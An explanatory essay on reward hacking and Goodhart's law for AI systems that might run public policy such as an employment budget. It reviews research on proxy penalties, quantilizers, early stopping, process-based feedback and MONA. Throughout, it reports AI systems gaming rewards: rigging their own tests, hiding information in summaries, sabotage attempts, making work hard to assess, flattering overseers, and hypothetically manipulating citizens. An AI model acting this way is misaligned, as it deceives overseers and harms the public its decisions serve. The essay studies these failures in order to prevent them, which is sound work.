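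The evidence is mixed on whether a model that learns to exploit one reward goes on to misbehave elsewhere. According to *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026), one study found that models which had learned to exploit coding rewards also attempted sabotage in 12% of cases in a safety test, while another found no general tendency towards self-preservation. This matters to governments because one model may serve many departments. If misbehaviour carries over from one task to another, a bad measure of waiting times in the health ministry could affect the model's advice on prisons.

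Better evaluation helps only if the AI doesn't undermine it. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes between an AI that shifts its effort towards whatever evaluators check and one that makes its work harder to assess. Checking more things helps with the first kind of AI. The paper conjectures, but doesn't prove, that sufficiently capable systems will start making their work harder to assess, which would weaken each new check evaluators add. For example, an AI could do this without making any false statements by writing a 900-page budget with every figure in an annex.

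Evaluators who notice cheating still have to decide how to score it. In a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, System A completes 50 properly, passes 20 by exploiting the test, and fails 30. System B completes 60 properly, passes 2 by exploiting the test, and fails 38.

| How evaluators treat cheating | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as success | 70% | 62% |
| Leave those tasks out | 62.5% | 61% |
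| Count it as failure | 50% | 60% |

System A wins under the first two methods and loses under the third. Leaving the tasks out can favor a system, because it might have failed them. Cheating that nobody notices counts as success under every method.

### "You get what you measure"

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that faults of this kind could add up to a gradual loss of human control over society. His argument, in the first part of *What failure looks like* ("You get what you measure"), has five steps.

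1. Anyone can pursue an easily measured goal by trial and error. To get Bob to vote for Alice, a campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work. To help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, someone has to understand the question, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good.
2. Machine learning widens this gap, since it can search a huge number of strategies for whatever scores well.
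3. Governments and companies will use that power by writing measures that stand in for what they want. Countries that hold back will fall behind economically and militarily.
4. As optimisation continues, the measures separate from the goals.
5. For a while people notice and repair the measures. Later the repairs become too complicated for them, so they hand the repairs to AI systems and judge those systems by measures too. In the end, attempts at large reforms meet resistance from many systems that each pursue a simple target.

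Policing shows what the fourth step might involve. A system judged by how few complaints it receives and how safe people say they feel may begin by preventing crime. Eventually, Christiano suggests, it will do better by hiding police failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. Similarly, if a legislature used AI to write laws that seem to solve problems, the highest-scoring laws could be those that make problems harder to see and come with a convincing story. He doesn't expect a clear moment of crisis, because people would be getting richer for some time and there would be reasonable arguments that all was well.

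Pan and colleagues' experiments support the fourth step on a small scale, and human governments have provided milder examples. The fifth step is much more speculative. In *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, Clarke (2020) tries to explain why people might not switch the systems off. A police chief may know that a crime-prediction program is unfair but keep it because, without it, reported crime would rise and the chief's career would suffer. Critics who have only a sense that something is wrong must argue against people who can point to figures. And if AI systems do the work of most doctors and lawyers, a country may close the schools it would need to train people to replace those systems.

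Clarke thinks the danger depends on how far ahead a system plans. A police AI that only tries to minimise complaints before midnight has no reason to run a long campaign against complaining, but it might still give better protection to people who don't complain. In a comment on the essay, the researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether relying on measures is always a bad choice. If a biased program brings less crime at lower cost than biased officers do, people might choose it even after thinking it over. He also argued that machine-learning systems are easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing individual officials with them needn't make manipulation harder to catch. He allowed that replacing a whole institution with a single system probably would.

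*Critiquing “What failure looks like”* gives a less gloomy example from history. The mathematician George Dantzig, who invented a powerful method of optimisation in the 1940s, used a computer to plan his own diet. It prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, it prescribed 200 stock cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and ate sensibly. He could see at once that the answers were absurd, and nobody else profited from them. A job-search programme that places people in 14-week jobs is harder to recognise as a failure, because its results look more like success.

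### Short training and long plans

About two years after Christiano's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo challenged it in a long public exchange with him. In part of his argument, Ngo assumed that Christiano meant only narrow systems, each trained on one measure. Christiano replied that he had also meant more capable systems, and Ngo no longer fully endorsed that part. But they still disagreed about how an AI would learn to make long plans.

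Ngo argued that developers can't easily train an AI on tasks that take years, because the results arrive too slowly. They will instead train it on a wide variety of short tasks and rely on it to carry sound reasoning over to long ones. This should make the AI less likely to learn to pursue any particular measure. Reducing reported crime over ten minutes has almost nothing in common with reducing it over ten years, so an AI is unlikely to learn the second by practising the first. It is more likely to learn something general, such as following instructions, and people can instruct it to prevent crime even if they can't measure how much it prevents.

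Christiano agreed that an AI may learn to plan over longer periods than it met in training, but replied that this doesn't give it better goals. An AI could do well in training by following instructions, or by doing whatever the person who gave them would rate highly. On short tasks that people check carefully, the two look the same. Suppose the region asks for lasting, decent work. Both kinds of AI may be excellent at planning five years ahead, but the one that follows instructions will look for programmes that lead to such work, while the other will look for programmes that the ministry will praise at the next review.

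Ngo found the first aim more natural. He pointed out that an AI receives instructions directly, but early in training it may not know that anyone is rating it, and it isn't yet good at fooling people. He also distinguished the easily collected feedback that developers use in training from the much more thorough checks that people can make once a system is in use. He expected whole academic disciplines to study the effects of powerful AI systems. A system that had never trained on those checks would have little practice at gaming them.

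Christiano answered that developers want systems that pass the thorough checks, so they will look for training methods that produce them. He added that an AI might need only a little extra training to aim at those checks too. He thought it was realistic to collect 10,000 past examples of plans that took a year. Neither of them claimed to know how this would turn out. Christiano put the chance that an AI would learn the intended goal, if people really tried, at somewhere between 25% and 75%.

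For public policy, the answer may differ by type of decision. A region that makes a yearly plan for each of 2,000 job-seekers will have 10,000 examples in five years. But it passes only one budget a year, so 500 regions would need 20 years to produce 10,000 budgets. Developers could therefore train an AI directly on one-year results for individuals, though the training would include all the faults of those results. For budgets, taxes and laws, they would have to rely on the kind of carry-over that Ngo and Christiano disagreed about.

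Ngo also doubted that measures put much pressure on politicians, since most voters pay little attention to legislation and governments routinely ignore economists' advice on how to raise GDP. He would have liked politicians to try harder to improve such figures. He thought that a rich society would have little need to hand power to systems for the sake of a last small gain in efficiency. Christiano replied that the advantage of easily measured goals comes mostly from inside an organisation, because a clear target keeps its members working towards the same thing.

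Evidence from human governments gives some support to each side. Ngo's picture fits Gilbert's account of officials who choose distant, diluted aims so that nobody can hold them to a result. Yet English hospital managers could lose their jobs over star ratings, and an American president fired the head of a statistics agency over one month's employment figures. Politicians may feel little pressure to improve results in general but a lot of pressure over a few well-known numbers. A government that rewarded an AI for results would probably choose its measures from those few numbers.

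### Two sources of drift

Christiano also said he didn't know whether AI systems would pursue the measures used in training, and that the answer might not matter much. One reason is that a government's decisions can drift towards a measure in two separate ways.

Drift inside the AI happens when training changes its decision rule, so that the same system responds differently to the same facts. For example, an AI that spends 30% of the budget on job-search help might spend 60% within a few years if it is trained on the 13-week share.

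Drift can also occur when no system changes, if people keep whichever system scores best. In an invented example, many regions each use one of two AI systems, neither of which learns after release. The patient system invests in long courses and has an average 13-week share of 50%. The hasty system places people quickly and averages 52%. Each region's share also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Every year, each region compares its share with that of another region chosen at random, and adopts the other region's system if the other region's share was higher.

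The hasty system beats the patient one in about 64% of these comparisons. If 10% of regions use it at the start, about 60% will use it after ten years and 87% after fifteen.

This process is slow, which supports Ngo's view that selection over years is a weak force compared with deliberate design. But selection can act on results that arrive too late or cost too much to be used in training, such as five-year employment or the thorough checks that Ngo hoped would stay out of the AI's reach.

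Developers combine the two when they train 50 versions of a system and release the one with the best score. Governments also combine them when they replace an AI with a larger model trained on the same measure. In Pan and colleagues' traffic case, switching to a larger model would have been enough to stop cars from merging and leave them waiting on the slip road indefinitely.

A region can find out which kind of drift it has by keeping a copy of every version and asking each to divide the same old budget, using the same files. If newer versions of one system put more money into job-search help, training has changed that system. If no system's answers have changed between versions, but more regions now use the systems that put more money into job-search help, the change has come from the people who choose between them. Freezing the AI's parameters would stop only the change that comes from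 training. Giving every region the same AI would stop the change that comes from people's choices, since nobody could choose a better-scoring rival, but any fault the AI picked up in training would reach every region at once.

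## Limiting optimisation and judging decisions by other means

Freezing an AI's parameters or giving every region the same system may stop the drift, but the decisions still follow a faulty measure. A government could instead limit how hard the AI pursues the measure, or judge its decisions by something other than later results. Researchers have tried both in simulators, games and language tasks, but nobody appears to have tried either on a real government budget.

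### Staying close to familiar behaviour

People usually choose a measure because it works under normal conditions. Average speed, for example, is a good guide to journey times while drivers behave as they usually do. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this. The measure must be positively correlated with the goal across the situations and choices that arise from some familiar behaviour, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a system trained on the measure does worse on the goal than the familiar behaviour did.

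This definition excludes measures that were poor from the start. It also sets current practice as the threshold, so a system that improves on it only slightly is disappointing but isn't reward hacking. The cars that wait on the slip road for ever in Pan and colleagues' experiment are an example of reward hacking, because journeys take longer than they would with human drivers.

Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a penalty from the AI's reward. The penalty grows as the AI brings about situations that were rare under the familiar behaviour. It rests on an inequality that they prove:

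goal gain ≥ (measure gain − √((1 − r²) × D)) / r

Both gains are measured in standard deviations, relative to the familiar behaviour, and r is the correlation between the measure and the goal under that behaviour. D, the chi-squared divergence, compares how often each combination of situation and choice occurs with the AI and without it. D is zero if these frequencies are the same and very large if the AI makes rare situations common.

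In an invented example, r is 0.8 and an AI raises the measure by 0.3 standard deviations by choosing one type of budget in 20% of cases, up from 10% under officials. D is then about 0.11, the square-root term is 0.2, and the goal must have risen by at least 0.125. If officials had chosen that type in only 1% of cases and the AI chooses it in 11%, the square-root term is about 0.6 and the lower limit is about −0.38, so the goal may have fallen. If officials had never chosen it, the inequality gives no lower limit.

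Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in the pandemic simulator, using a measure that left out political cost. To represent familiar behaviour, they trained a model to imitate a mixture of hand-written strategies and strategies that real governments used. The table gives the median score on the goal over five runs, and higher is better.

| How the AI chose restrictions | Score on the goal |
|---|---|
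| Trained on the measure, no penalty | −29.6 |
| Familiar behaviour | −12.3 |
| Trained on the measure, penalty for unfamiliar choices | −12.3 |
| Trained on the measure, penalty for unfamiliar situations | −10.7 |
| Trained on the goal itself | −2.7 |

A penalty for unfamiliar choices compares each choice with what the familiar behaviour would have done in the same situation. The penalty prevented the damage but brought no improvement. Small changes in choices can add up to a very different situation. In the diabetes simulator, a decision rule that gave slightly less insulin than usual took the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The employment region could have the same problem. Officials have often moved 1% of the budget from one programme to another, so an AI that takes 1% of the budget each year from support for people in poor health would move a fifth of the budget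 in 20 years without ever making an unusual choice.

Penalising unfamiliar situations did better, but it closed only about a sixth of the gap between familiar behaviour and an AI trained on the goal. In the traffic and diabetes simulators, the best version of the penalty closed more than four-fifths of that gap. (For diabetes, Laidlaw and colleagues made health the goal and cost the measure, the reverse of the case that Pan and colleagues describe.)

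These scores are also somewhat optimistic, because each is for the best of several penalty strengths, which the researchers could identify only because their simulator measured the goal. With the chi-squared penalty on situations, the choice of strength mattered little, since six of the seven strengths beat familiar behaviour. An alternative penalty, which grows much more slowly as rare situations become common, reached −10.2 at its best, but half of its 14 strengths gave worse results than no penalty. A ministry that can't observe the goal could easily choose one of those.

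### When existing policy is a poor guide

The score of the AI trained on the goal shows that much better responses to the simulated pandemic existed. The penalty kept the other AI from finding most of them because it applies equally to unfamiliar improvements and unfamiliar mistakes. If a region had always neglected people in poor health, its AI would go on neglecting them, and this would not be reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

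New conditions are a different problem. In March 2020 no government had a familiar way to handle COVID-19, and the strategies that Laidlaw and colleagues imitated came from later in the pandemic. A recession can also create unfamiliar situations for the region whatever the AI does, and a correlation estimated in good years may not hold during one.

The region could base its definition of familiar behaviour on several other regions, or extend it gradually through small policy experiments. If a trial shows that generous support for people in poor health works, officials can add it to the familiar range, and the AI can then choose it without a large penalty. Trials would take years for programmes with slow results, but the AI would move away from current practice in a direction that somebody had checked.

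Even then, the guarantee requires a good measure. The measure can't rise by more than the square root of D, and with an r of 0.8 it must rise by at least 60% of that maximum before the inequality rules out a loss. Under the American job-training law JTPA, early scores usually explained less than 3% of the variation in later gains between groups. That implies a correlation of at most 0.17, so the measure would have to rise by at least 98.5% of the maximum. Limiting how hard the AI optimises such a measure reduces the harm but leaves hardly any benefit.

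### Stopping early

Developers can also stop optimising before performance on the goal starts to fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained systems in many small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees, with a goal and a measure that differed by varying amounts. In 19.3% of the experiments, performance on the goal rose and then fell as optimisation increased.

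Their explanation is geometric and can be pictured as a hiker in a fenced field. The goal improves to the north and the measure improves to the north-east, so walking north-east improves both. At the edge of the field, the hiker can only follow the fence. If the fence runs east-south-east, following it still raises the measure, though more slowly, but lowers the goal. The fence stands for the limits on what a system can do, and the angle between north and north-east stands for the difference between goal and measure.

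The hiker can avoid the loss without knowing where north is, as long as they know that the goal lies within 45 degrees of the measure. They stop when a step raises the measure by less than 71% (the sine of 45 degrees) of what the first steps did. Until then, every goal within 45 degrees of the measure is rising too. With an angle of 10 degrees, the hiker could continue until the rate fell to 17% of its initial value.

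This rule prevented the fall in every experiment. But Karwowski and colleagues found that it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as further optimisation might harm any goal within the assumed angle, even if it would not harm the real one. If the assumed angle is too small, the rule may give no protection.

Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can tell beforehand when optimisation will begin to do harm. The stopping rule instead requires an estimate of how far the measure could be from the goal, which is somewhat easier to make. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that expert judgement could help with this estimate. In the region, the AI could move €1 million at a time between programmes. If the first million adds 0.5 points to the predicted 13-week share and the assumed angle is 45 degrees, the AI should stop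 when another million would add less than about 0.35 points.

Stopping the search within each system doesn't stop selection between systems, however, if the ministry still licenses whichever version has the highest share.

### Choosing at random among good options

Jessica Taylor proposed in *Quantilizers* (2016) that an AI choose at random from a set of good options instead of taking the best. The region's AI could draw up 1,000 budgets like those officials have written in the past, rank them by predicted 13-week share, and pick one of the top 100 at random.

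This makes any given budget at most ten times as likely to be chosen as it was under the officials. If one in 10,000 of their budgets would have led to a disaster that no measure covers, the AI's risk is at most one in 1,000. An AI that always took the top-ranked budget might choose a disastrous one every time it was available and scored well.

In the earlier example with bell curves, this caution gives up some benefit when errors are independent. The best-scoring of 1,000 programmes delivers about 1.4 more than the average one, while a random choice from the top tenth delivers about 0.8 more. When programmes with small effects tend to have errors that raise their scores, the best-scoring programme delivers about 1.1 less than average and the random choice about 0.6 less. In that case a quantiliser roughly halves the loss, but it still does worse than ignoring the measure.

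The protection weakens when the AI makes a series of decisions. If officials cut the budget for tracing hard-to-find people in one year out of ten, and each year's decision is independent, they would cut it ten years in a row about once in ten billion decades. But if such cuts always raise the 13-week share enough to reach the top tenth, a quantiliser that starts afresh each year will choose a cut every time. To prevent this, the AI would have to choose at random among ten-year plans, and the region has few past examples of those.

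Random choice also gives analysts the probabilities they need to compare options fairly. But it may be harder to defend in public, since a minister would have to explain why the region adopted the 63rd-best of 1,000 budgets.

### Judging the reasons for a decision

All these limits leave a results-based measure in place. Process-based feedback replaces it with a judgement of the reasons and steps behind a decision, which people can make before the decision has any results. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought argued that AI developers should rely on it more for tasks such as long-range forecasting and policy decisions, where results come too late or are too unclear to learn from. Engineers building a space telescope already work this way. They check the design and each component because they can't launch thousands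 of telescopes to see which ones work.

*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared the two approaches on primary-school arithmetic. One language model learned only from whether its final answers were right, and another learned to imitate people's worked solutions. The two models got about the same share of answers right, but among the solutions with correct answers, human reviewers found reasoning mistakes in about 20% of the first model's and 11% of the second's. In the best system, which used a separate model to score solutions, the figure was 3.4%.

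In arithmetic, judging the process didn't noticeably reduce the number of correct answers, though supplying full solutions took people more work than supplying final answers. Bad reasoning rarely leads to the right number, so we can also learn a fair amount about the reasoning from the results. We can learn much less from results in policy, because a useless AI often gets better figures by luck.

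The region could ask reviewers to judge a proposed budget by whether it estimates effects instead of raw shares, considers who would lose, and uses evidence from similar programmes. They could do this in days and would not confuse good luck with good judgement. But the reasoning behind a budget is harder to check than arithmetic, because economists may disagree about whether, for example, a wage subsidy creates jobs. The AI's stated reasons may also have little to do with how it reached the proposal. A model rewarded for reasons that look sound could learn to write them for any budget.

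### Rewarding each step by a forecast

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm gives earlier choices credit for later rewards, so a system can learn long plans, including plans that nobody wanted. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed an alternative in *MONA* ("myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval"). Training is myopic, or short-sighted, because each step earns only its own reward. An overseer provides the longer view by forecasting how useful the step will be and including that forecast in the reward.

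In the region, an AI might cut the money for tracing people in year one and benefit from a higher 13-week share in year two. Ordinary training would reward the cut for the later rise and make such cuts more likely. With MONA, an overseer rates the cut in year one, and the results in year two don't change that rating. If the overseer sees no good reason for the cut, the AI learns not to propose it. The AI also gets feedback on a course without waiting the five years its benefits may take to appear.

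Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its reward depended on the program passing those tests. Ordinary training led it to write undemanding tests. In another, a model summarised loan applications before deciding on them, and ordinary training led it to hide information in the summaries that they were supposed to leave out. The third was a simple game in which a simulated robot could block a camera with one box and then collect rewards for several others. MONA prevented the unwanted strategy in all three.

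Karwowski and colleagues also observed that Goodhart's law has milder effects on systems that give little weight to later rewards. But these systems can still exploit a fault that raises their reward in a single step, such as a rule that leaves untraceable people out of the 13-week share. An overseer would have to notice that kind of fault.

MONA performs worse than ordinary training when a good plan looks bad at the start. Ordinary training can discover such a plan by trying it, whereas MONA can find it only if the overseer recognises the value of each step. An overseer who thinks vocational training wastes money will give it low ratings, and evidence from year five won't correct those ratings unless the overseer learns from it. The loss would be large in chess, because a program can learn strategies that no human would have approved. It is probably smaller in public budgeting, because ordinary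 training has so few reliable long-term results to learn from.

### Approval is also a measure

Approval is also a measure, so an AI that depends on it may learn to flatter its overseers, hide the weak points of a proposal or write very persuasively. Laidlaw and colleagues provide some evidence that optimisation can exploit a stand-in for human approval. They trained a language model to score well on a small scorer that predicted which answers people prefer, and treated a larger, more reliable scorer as the goal. The larger scorer's score fell from 16.4 to 9.2 without a penalty, but rose slightly, to 16.9, with the chi-squared penalty.

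Defenders of approval can reply that MONA at least rules out rewards for long campaigns of manipulation. If the AI uses three budgets to win the reviewers' trust so that they will accept a bad fourth one, the success of the fourth doesn't reinforce the other three. Reviewers can also ask questions, check a claim against the records, or have a second AI argue the opposite case, none of which is possible with a fixed figure. They could read the proposal as a plain table of amounts and expected effects before they see the AI's arguments for it.

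This reply is convincing about long schemes but less so about shared mistakes. If all the reviewers believe in quick placement, a sincere AI and a manipulative one will both get approval for it. The region could check for this by comparing old approvals with later results, but it would have to be careful how it used the comparison. If the ministry replaced reviewers whenever the budgets they approved had a low 13-week share, the remaining reviewers would soon approve whatever raised that share, and the AI would again pursue the old measure through them.

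### Votes and verbal descriptions

Approval could come from the people a decision affects instead of a panel of experts. *Human-Centred Mechanism Design with Democratic AI* (Koster et al., 2022) describes an AI trained to win votes in an investment game. Four players received unequal amounts of money and decided how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among them. The AI learned its rule from simulated players that imitated people. Human players then tried two rules and voted for the one they preferred.

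The AI's rule won majorities against equal shares, shares in proportion to what each player had put in, and a rule that took account of how much each could afford. It partly offset the initial inequality and gave little to players who contributed little. It also did better than human referees who tried to win votes. Nobody had to define fairness for the AI, because the players could express their own ideas of it by voting.

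The game lacked most of the difficulties of government. Players saw the results of both rules within minutes, while the region's residents live under only one budget at a time and may not know for years whether it worked. Votes also measure how many people prefer a rule but not how badly it hurts the rest, so the AI might win votes by neglecting a small group with expensive needs. Koster and colleagues discuss the danger of a tyrannical majority and say their results do not justify letting AI make policy without human intervention.

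People might also describe what they want in words and let software turn the description into a reward. The simplest method is to ask a language model to write the reward formula, but this is unreliable. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) found that formulas written from even a very detailed description were often no better than those written without one.

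They propose a method with more steps. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and agree on a short list of things to measure. For a pandemic, the list might contain the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the rules. The software then invents pairs of possible results that differ in at most two respects and asks which is better. For example, a person might choose between fewer critical cases under long, strict rules and more cases under looser ones. The software calculates how much weight each item should get from these answers, which people can give without living through a bad lockdown.

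In the pandemic simulator, the researchers compared the resulting rewards with two formulas for the goal, one that left out political cost and one that included it. After 2,000 simulated answers, the rewards put about 97% of pairs of simulated pandemics in the same order as the first formula (a rank correlation of 0.94) and about 87% in the same order as the second (0.73). When a language model answered the questions using a realistic written description of the goal without political cost, the correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.68 for a formula that the model wrote directly from the same description.

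Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used no human respondents, and they acknowledge that people may find it hard to judge results that could never happen. They also tested only how the rewards rank simulated pandemics and did not train an AI on those rewards. Training matters because, as Laidlaw and colleagues show, a reward can agree with the goal on familiar cases and fail once an AI optimises it.

The method could still be useful to a legislature, because it produces a list of items and weights that members can read and debate. In the employment region, "lasting, decent work" might become months in work, pay and job satisfaction, and residents could say how much pay they would give up for a more secure job. The list would matter as much as the weights, because if neither language model included people who are too ill to work, residents' answers could not add them.

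### Results and reasons in the employment budget

The region should probably still use results to decide questions that it can test on individuals within a year or two, such as how long a job-search course should last, which reminder letter works best, and which job-seekers benefit from an adviser's call. It can estimate all of these effects by random assignment, and early indicators can help when later results are slow. The AI could search fairly freely here, with a cap on the money any new option receives before a trial confirms it.

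Reasons should carry more weight in decisions that are made once a year and affect everyone, such as how much to spend on vocational training or whether to cut support for people in poor health. For each large change, the AI would state the expected effect, who would lose by it and what evidence would prove that prediction wrong. Reviewers would rate the proposal before the results were known, and developers would train the AI on those ratings. Any proposal to change how the region counts people in work should go to the statistics office, even if the AI describes it as a technical correction.

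Careful review takes a lot of time. If five reviewers each spend two hours on each of 200 proposals, that is 2,000 hours, or more than a year of full-time work for one person. The region could spare that time for large budget changes but not for a yearly plan for each of 2,000 job-seekers, which would take 20,000 hours. Reviewers could read a random sample of those plans instead.

For the yearly budget, the reviewers would still use results as evidence and as a reason to stop a programme. Each proposal should state when to expect an effect, and the reviewers should reconsider a programme that shows none by then. The AI would receive their new judgement of the programme, with no automatic penalty for the poor result.

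Legal protections, such as a hearing before anyone loses a benefit, should not depend on either kind of feedback.

### Who revises the measure

Any measure that remains in use will need revision. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) argues that overseers of AI should expect measures to decay and plan for it. The essay is about tests of AI systems, but much of its advice also applies to an AI that governs. It recommends regular independent reviews, several evaluators with different incentives, and sunset clauses, under which a measure lapses unless someone shows that it still works.

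In the region, the legislature would define the goal, because the choice between more jobs and better ones is political. The statistics office would define and collect the figures. A separate review body, including employers, trade unions and people who have used the programmes, would then decide whether the 13-week share still predicts lasting work. The AI could report faults in the measure, but it should have no vote on the replacement.

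Issues in Science and Technology lists several warning signs that reviewers could watch for: scores suddenly approach their maximum, differences between the best systems shrink, or the measure improves while the real results do not. Suppose the 13-week shares in ten regions once ranged from 45% to 60% and now range from 58% to 60%. If employment after one year hasn't improved, the systems have probably learned how to reach the 13-week mark. The review body should check for these signs in programmes that the AI has recently chosen.

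The essay says reviewers should also question the assumptions behind a failed measure. The reform of JTPA's scores mainly changed when outcomes were measured, whereas a deeper review might have examined why the scores counted people who would have found work anyway. The essay argues for procedures that settle who takes part in a decision and what counts as evidence of harm, so that people can raise problems that no existing figure covers. In the region, a group of former trainees might then be able to require the review body to look at their case.

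Politicians can also misuse revision. A minister with bad figures might declare the measure out of date just before an election. The region could reduce this risk by fixing the review dates in advance and publishing the old and new figures side by side for a few years. The essay cites a similar idea in American rules for medical devices that use AI, which require a plan written in advance for how a system may change and how to check the changes.

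Procedures also work slowly. A rule that measures expire every three years would have ended JTPA's original scores sooner than the department did, but an AI could exploit a new measure long before its first review. Between reviews, the region would still need to limit how widely the AI searches and how much money it can move at once.
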